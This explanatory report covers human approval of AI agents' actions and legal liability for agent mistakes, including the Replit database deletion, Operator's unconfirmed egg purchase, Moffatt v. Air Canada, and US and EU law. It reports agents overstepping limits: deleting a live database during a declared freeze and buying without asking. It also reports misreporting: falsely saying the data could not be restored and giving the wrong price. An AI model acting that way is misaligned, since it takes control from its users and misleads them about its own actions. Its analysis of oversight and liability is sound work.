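Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the second model blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The improvement can't be calculated from the 40% and 7% figures, because the first counts actions at selected companies and the second counts chats everywhere. None of these figures measures how many harmful actions got through.

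### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin was nine days into an experiment to build an application with the agent. Tom's Hardware reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze", and SFist (2025) reports that the agent's directions also included "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

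Lemkin had therefore asked to be a required human for every change. But his instructions were only part of the model's input, and nothing in the product stopped the agent from violating them. The agent could reach the live database from its development environment. By the do-nothing test, Lemkin was at most a backup, and he learned of the deletion too late to act as one.

The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent wrote that it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment". That statement is poor evidence of what went wrong, since the same agent had just been mistaken about the backups.

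Masad accepted fault on the company's behalf. NDTV reports that on 20 July he called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause. Replit could not point to an approval from Lemkin. If he had clicked through a prompt for the command that caused the deletion, as most of Anthropic's testers did, it would have been much easier to blame him.

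Replit announced three changes:

- It began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on the first can't damage the second.
- It improved the system for restoring earlier versions.
- It started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any.

Only the planning mode enforces what Lemkin had asked for. The other two changes reduce the harm from a bad command whether or not anyone is watching. They would probably have helped him more than another approval prompt, because he was already watching closely enough to give the agent repeated orders.

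People have confused instructions with controls elsewhere too. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Should anyone have to approve?

Anthropic argued in its February study that it was too early for lawmakers to prescribe how people supervise agents. It said requiring a human to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules that focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene, which is roughly what Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

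Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, since it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes. But the evidence mostly supports its case against requiring approval for *every* action. People rejected few of the dangerous commands in its coding test, and the prompts took up time they could have spent on more important checks. Even Yan's participants, who had only 18 readable requests to review, let through about 40% of the unauthorised actions.

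The argument is much weaker for actions that nobody can undo. A person monitoring an agent can stop a long job that is going wrong, but a command to delete a database may finish before they have read it. A person can control such actions only if the agent needs their approval beforehand.

Such a rule could take users little time. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of agents' actions were judged irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At the speed of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, approving 1,000 actions with a conventional prompt would take about four and a half hours. Approving only the eight irreversible ones would take less than five minutes, even with the slower, more informative display. With so few prompts, users might also pay some attention to each one.

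Asking for approval only before irreversible actions depends on identifying those actions correctly. Deleting a file is reversible only if a copy exists, and the command looks the same either way. A cautious product would prompt the user whenever this was unclear. If that meant ten times as many prompts, users would still see only 80 per 1,000 actions.

Showing fewer prompts won't be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Users also need to be asked questions they can answer. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people push back when they understand a proposal and have a view on it. A user may know that an "old" database is still in use when nothing available to the second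 model shows it. Knowledge of this kind made human review worthwhile in child welfare cases in Allegheny County.

Both sides favor human review of high-stakes changes but disagree over whether to require it. Anthropic still recommends that people review such changes to live systems themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. But a recommendation leaves the choice to each user, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions were starting with the checks bypassed.

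A product can enforce the rule better than a user's instruction can. Claude Code already has a short list of actions that it won't approve automatically in any mode, but users who bypass permissions can switch off the prompt for dangerous deletion commands. That prompt is probably the one most worth keeping. Making it permanent would annoy people who run agents on disposable machines, so an exception for isolated environments seems reasonable.

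Lawmakers who want more than an approval button could require evidence that the approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the company's policy states. It proposes testing reviewers with planted bad requests, which the software blocks before they can do harm, and recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A rule based on how many planted requests reviewers catch would meet much of Anthropic's objection, because a company couldn't comply just by adding prompts.

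## Purchases and promises made by AI agents

A chatbot can mislead a customer about a refund, and a shopping agent can spend its user's money, without anyone approving either action. The law mostly treats such software as a tool and holds the person or company using it responsible. An airline therefore had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and a shopper may have to pay for an agent's unwanted purchase.

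### A refund the airline didn't offer

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could still get a reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

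No employee checked the answer before Moffatt saw it. Moffatt bought outbound and return tickets, and applied for the discount six days after the first purchase. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The airline may not have put it that way. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the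 website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, so arithmetic errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.

The ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt also won on negligence, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that could show careful testing, or a clear and fair contract term, might do better. The argument that a chatbot is responsible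 for its own actions would probably fail anywhere, if only because a chatbot has no money.

### Eggs for $31.43

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses its own web browser, to customers paying $200 a month. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) stated that the agent "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order. The user was therefore supposed to be a required human at the checkout.

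About two weeks later, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. As he describes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he gave it access to his accounts with grocery delivery services, which had his credit cards on file, and then walked away from his computer. Operator bought a dozen eggs through Instacart without asking him. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the price as $19.68. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert in his credit card app.

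OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter confirmation requirements.

OpenAI knew about such lapses at launch. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, across 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the times it should have. If that rate applied to each purchase independently, someone who made ten purchases would have a 57% chance of at least one going through without confirmation. Most of those would be purchases the user wanted, so the rate of real harm would be much lower. In a separate trial of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, the model made five mistakes that were severe or hard to reverse, including a wrong food order. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut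 the risk by about 90%. If the same reduction applies to severe or hard-to-reverse mistakes, about one task in 200 would still end in one, which may be tolerable for groceries but not for large payments.

OpenAI had trained the model to request approval, but nothing seems to have blocked the payment when it didn't. Fowler was a required human only if the model requested his approval, much like Jason Lemkin when Replit's agent deleted his database. OpenAI had a firmer control, called watch mode, for sensitive sites such as email. It pauses Operator if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, so it passes the do-nothing test, but it evidently didn't apply to Fowler's grocery order. A bank could provide a similar check, which the agent couldn't skip, by asking the cardholder to approve each payment.

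### Contracts that nobody read

American law dealt with automated purchases long before AI agents could make them. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one "without review or action by an individual".

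Two such programs can make a binding contract. In the version published by the Maine Legislature, this holds "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they reached. The drafters had ordinary commerce in mind, such as a carmaker's computer ordering parts and a supplier's computer accepting the order. Neither company could rely on the arrangement if the other could get out of the contract because nobody had read the order.

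The drafters' comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to fit.

The Act also protects people who make mistakes when dealing with a machine. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's automated website. The shopper can undo the order if:

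- the website gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error;
- the shopper tells the shop promptly after learning of the error;
- the shopper takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroys them if the shop asks;
- the shopper hasn't used the goods or benefited from them.

The shop can't remove this right in its terms, but the right no longer applies if the shop adds a confirmation screen that shows the order before the shopper commits to it. The shopper then has to rely on the general law of mistake, which offers less protection to someone who made the error alone. It tends to help only if the shop had reason to know of the error or enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair.

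This is a sensible incentive for shops, since a confirmation screen catches many typing errors. However, the Act's test is only whether the shopper had an opportunity to correct the error, not whether the screen was effective in prompting them to do so. Hossain and colleagues found that many people approve requests they should reject. Under European data protection law, by contrast, it matters whether human involvement in an automated decision was meaningful.

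The right to undo an order is also limited to errors made by a person. If the shopper's own AI agent orders 1,000 items by mistake, the drafters' comments call this a system error and generally leave it to the law of mistake.

| What happened | Confirmation | Shopper's position |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper types the wrong quantity | None | Can undo the order if the other conditions are met |
| Shopper types the wrong quantity | The shop's website shows the order and the shopper accepts it | Must rely on the general law of mistake |
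| Shopper's AI agent orders the wrong quantity | None | Must rely on the general law of mistake, or argue that the order wasn't theirs |
| Shopper's AI agent proposes the wrong quantity | The agent asks and the shopper approves | Will find it very hard to argue that the order wasn't theirs |

Fowler would have been in the third position if he had disputed the purchase with Instacart. His best argument would have been that he had asked for a search, so the order wasn't his act. The Act attributes an electronic agent's actions to the person using it, but the drafters' example is a computer programmed to place orders. However, Fowler had given Operator access to accounts with saved cards, and Instacart couldn't have known his instructions. Instacart seems to have the better case, though the Act doesn't clearly settle it.

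If Operator had asked for approval and Fowler had tapped "yes" without reading, he would have had almost no case. A confirmation step protects users who read it, but when a user approves without reading, it mainly protects the shop and the agent's developer, because the software's mistake then counts as the user's decision.

### Why an AI agent isn't a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. The agent owes that person, the principal, loyalty and obedience, and may have to pay for the consequences of exceeding their authority. If Fowler had sent a human assistant to compare egg prices and the assistant had bought eggs, he could have asked the assistant for his $31.43 back. Under the 2006 Restatement of agency law, a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act uses the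 word "agent" but doesn't include software in its list of legal persons.

An AI agent can't owe damages and has no property from which to pay them, but the law could change this. A corporation isn't human either, yet it can own property, make contracts and be sued, so some people have proposed a similar status for AI.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that company law may already allow something close to electronic personhood, because a person could set up a limited liability company, put software in control of it and then withdraw. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes letting advanced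 AI systems hold property, make contracts and sue, mainly so that they would have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them.

The main objection, made by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), is that people could use the new legal person to escape their own liability, leaving victims with little means of redress. Suppose a company places its trading agent in a separate entity with $10,000, and the agent causes losses of $250,000. The victims would recover 4% of what they lost, and the company would have less reason to test the agent properly.

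Lawmakers could require the entity to carry enough insurance. But then the insurer pays, and lawmakers could just as easily make the company buy the insurance without creating a new legal person. The shield objection is strong against personhood as a way to compensate victims. It is weaker against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which concerns how AI systems themselves might behave, although that proposal depends on those systems having goals that property could serve.

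Lawmakers have so far opposed making AI systems legal persons. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea of "electronic persons" in 2018, and in 2020 the European Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it.

### What the terms of service leave to the user

Contract law decides whether a shop can hold the user to an order. The developer's terms of service then affect whether the user can recover the money from the developer, and those terms mostly favour the developer.

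OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 made users responsible for evaluating output, with human review where appropriate, and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the last 12 months' fees for the service. Anthropic's consumer terms that year dealt with agents more directly. They made users responsible for actions Claude took for them and warned that these might contain errors or not go as intended. They capped liability at $100 or six months' fees. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan likewise leaves the losses of its AI agent with the client.

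A cap of this kind wouldn't have stopped Fowler from recovering $31.43, since he was paying $200 a month. He would have had difficulty showing that OpenAI owed him anything, because its terms offered the service without guarantees. His best evidence would have been the company's public promise that Operator would ask first. The cap matters far more to a small business whose agent orders $20,000 of the wrong stock.

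A developer's terms can reasonably make users responsible for instructions they give and purchases they approve. Terms that make users responsible for a purchase they never requested and had no chance to stop are harder to defend, because only the developer could have prevented it. Such terms put the user in a moral crumple zone by contract, though consumer law may limit how far a court will enforce them. They also don't bind people who never agreed to them, so a shop or a stranger harmed by an agent can still sue the developer.

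### California's ban on blaming the AI

California now bars the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The provision began as the bill AB 316. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a 78–0 vote for the final version in the state Assembly, and the bill became law on 13 October 2025. The law firm Baker Botts says the ban took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted".

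The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was concerned about more serious harm than a bad refund. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that other people were at fault. A developer could therefore argue that a user approved the harmful action or failed to supervise the agent. The law stops companies from blaming the machine, but they can still shift blame to a backup human, as Tesla largely did in the Benavides case.

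The law also applies to people who merely use AI. If someone's shopping agent harms a third party, that person can't argue in defense that the agent acted alone. The law would do little for Fowler, because OpenAI could rely on its terms without blaming Operator's autonomy.

### Europe's liability rules for software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Victims must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive covers software and, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

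The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). This could soon matter for AI agents, because their developers often replace the underlying model. Whether a new model counts as a substantial modification will probably depend on how much it changes the risk.

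The harm must be of a kind the directive covers. As ActuIA points out, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. These limits exclude most of the incidents in which AI agents have caused trouble so far:

- Moffatt's airfare and Fowler's eggs were purely financial losses, so the directive wouldn't cover either.
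- Lemkin's database held business data, which the directive also excludes.
- If an agent permanently deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim.
- If an agent ordered the wrong medicine because of a defect and somebody became ill after taking it, that person could claim for the injury.

For harm it does cover, the directive overrides terms of service that exclude or limit liability. However, a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A developer might argue that someone who approved the order for the wrong medicine was partly at fault, so a confirmation step could shift some of the cost to the user in Europe too.

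A second directive would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims involving AI, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new European approach. The Commission president's centrist allies in Parliament disagree with one another over AI liability rules, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). One Green member argued for such rules by saying that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in the house.

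### When there is no user to blame

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over security breaches involving their AI agents during testing in summer 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the companies' replies. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers since 2 August and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

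These cases differ from Fowler's because the companies that developed the agents were also running them. No customer had accepted terms of service or clicked an approval button, so the companies are the obvious ones to answer for what happened.

Developers may still have a defence in the AI Act's exemption for research. Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers were already disputing whether the exemption covered the incidents when the Commission made its inquiries in October. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption does cover the incidents, a developer could have fewer duties under the Act while testing an agent than after releasing it, even though the agent can harm outsiders at either stage.

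A fine wouldn't compensate the organisations whose systems the agents breached. The new product liability directive probably wouldn't either, because it compensates only individuals and covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. Those organisations would have to rely on national law, and might have to prove that the developer was careless.
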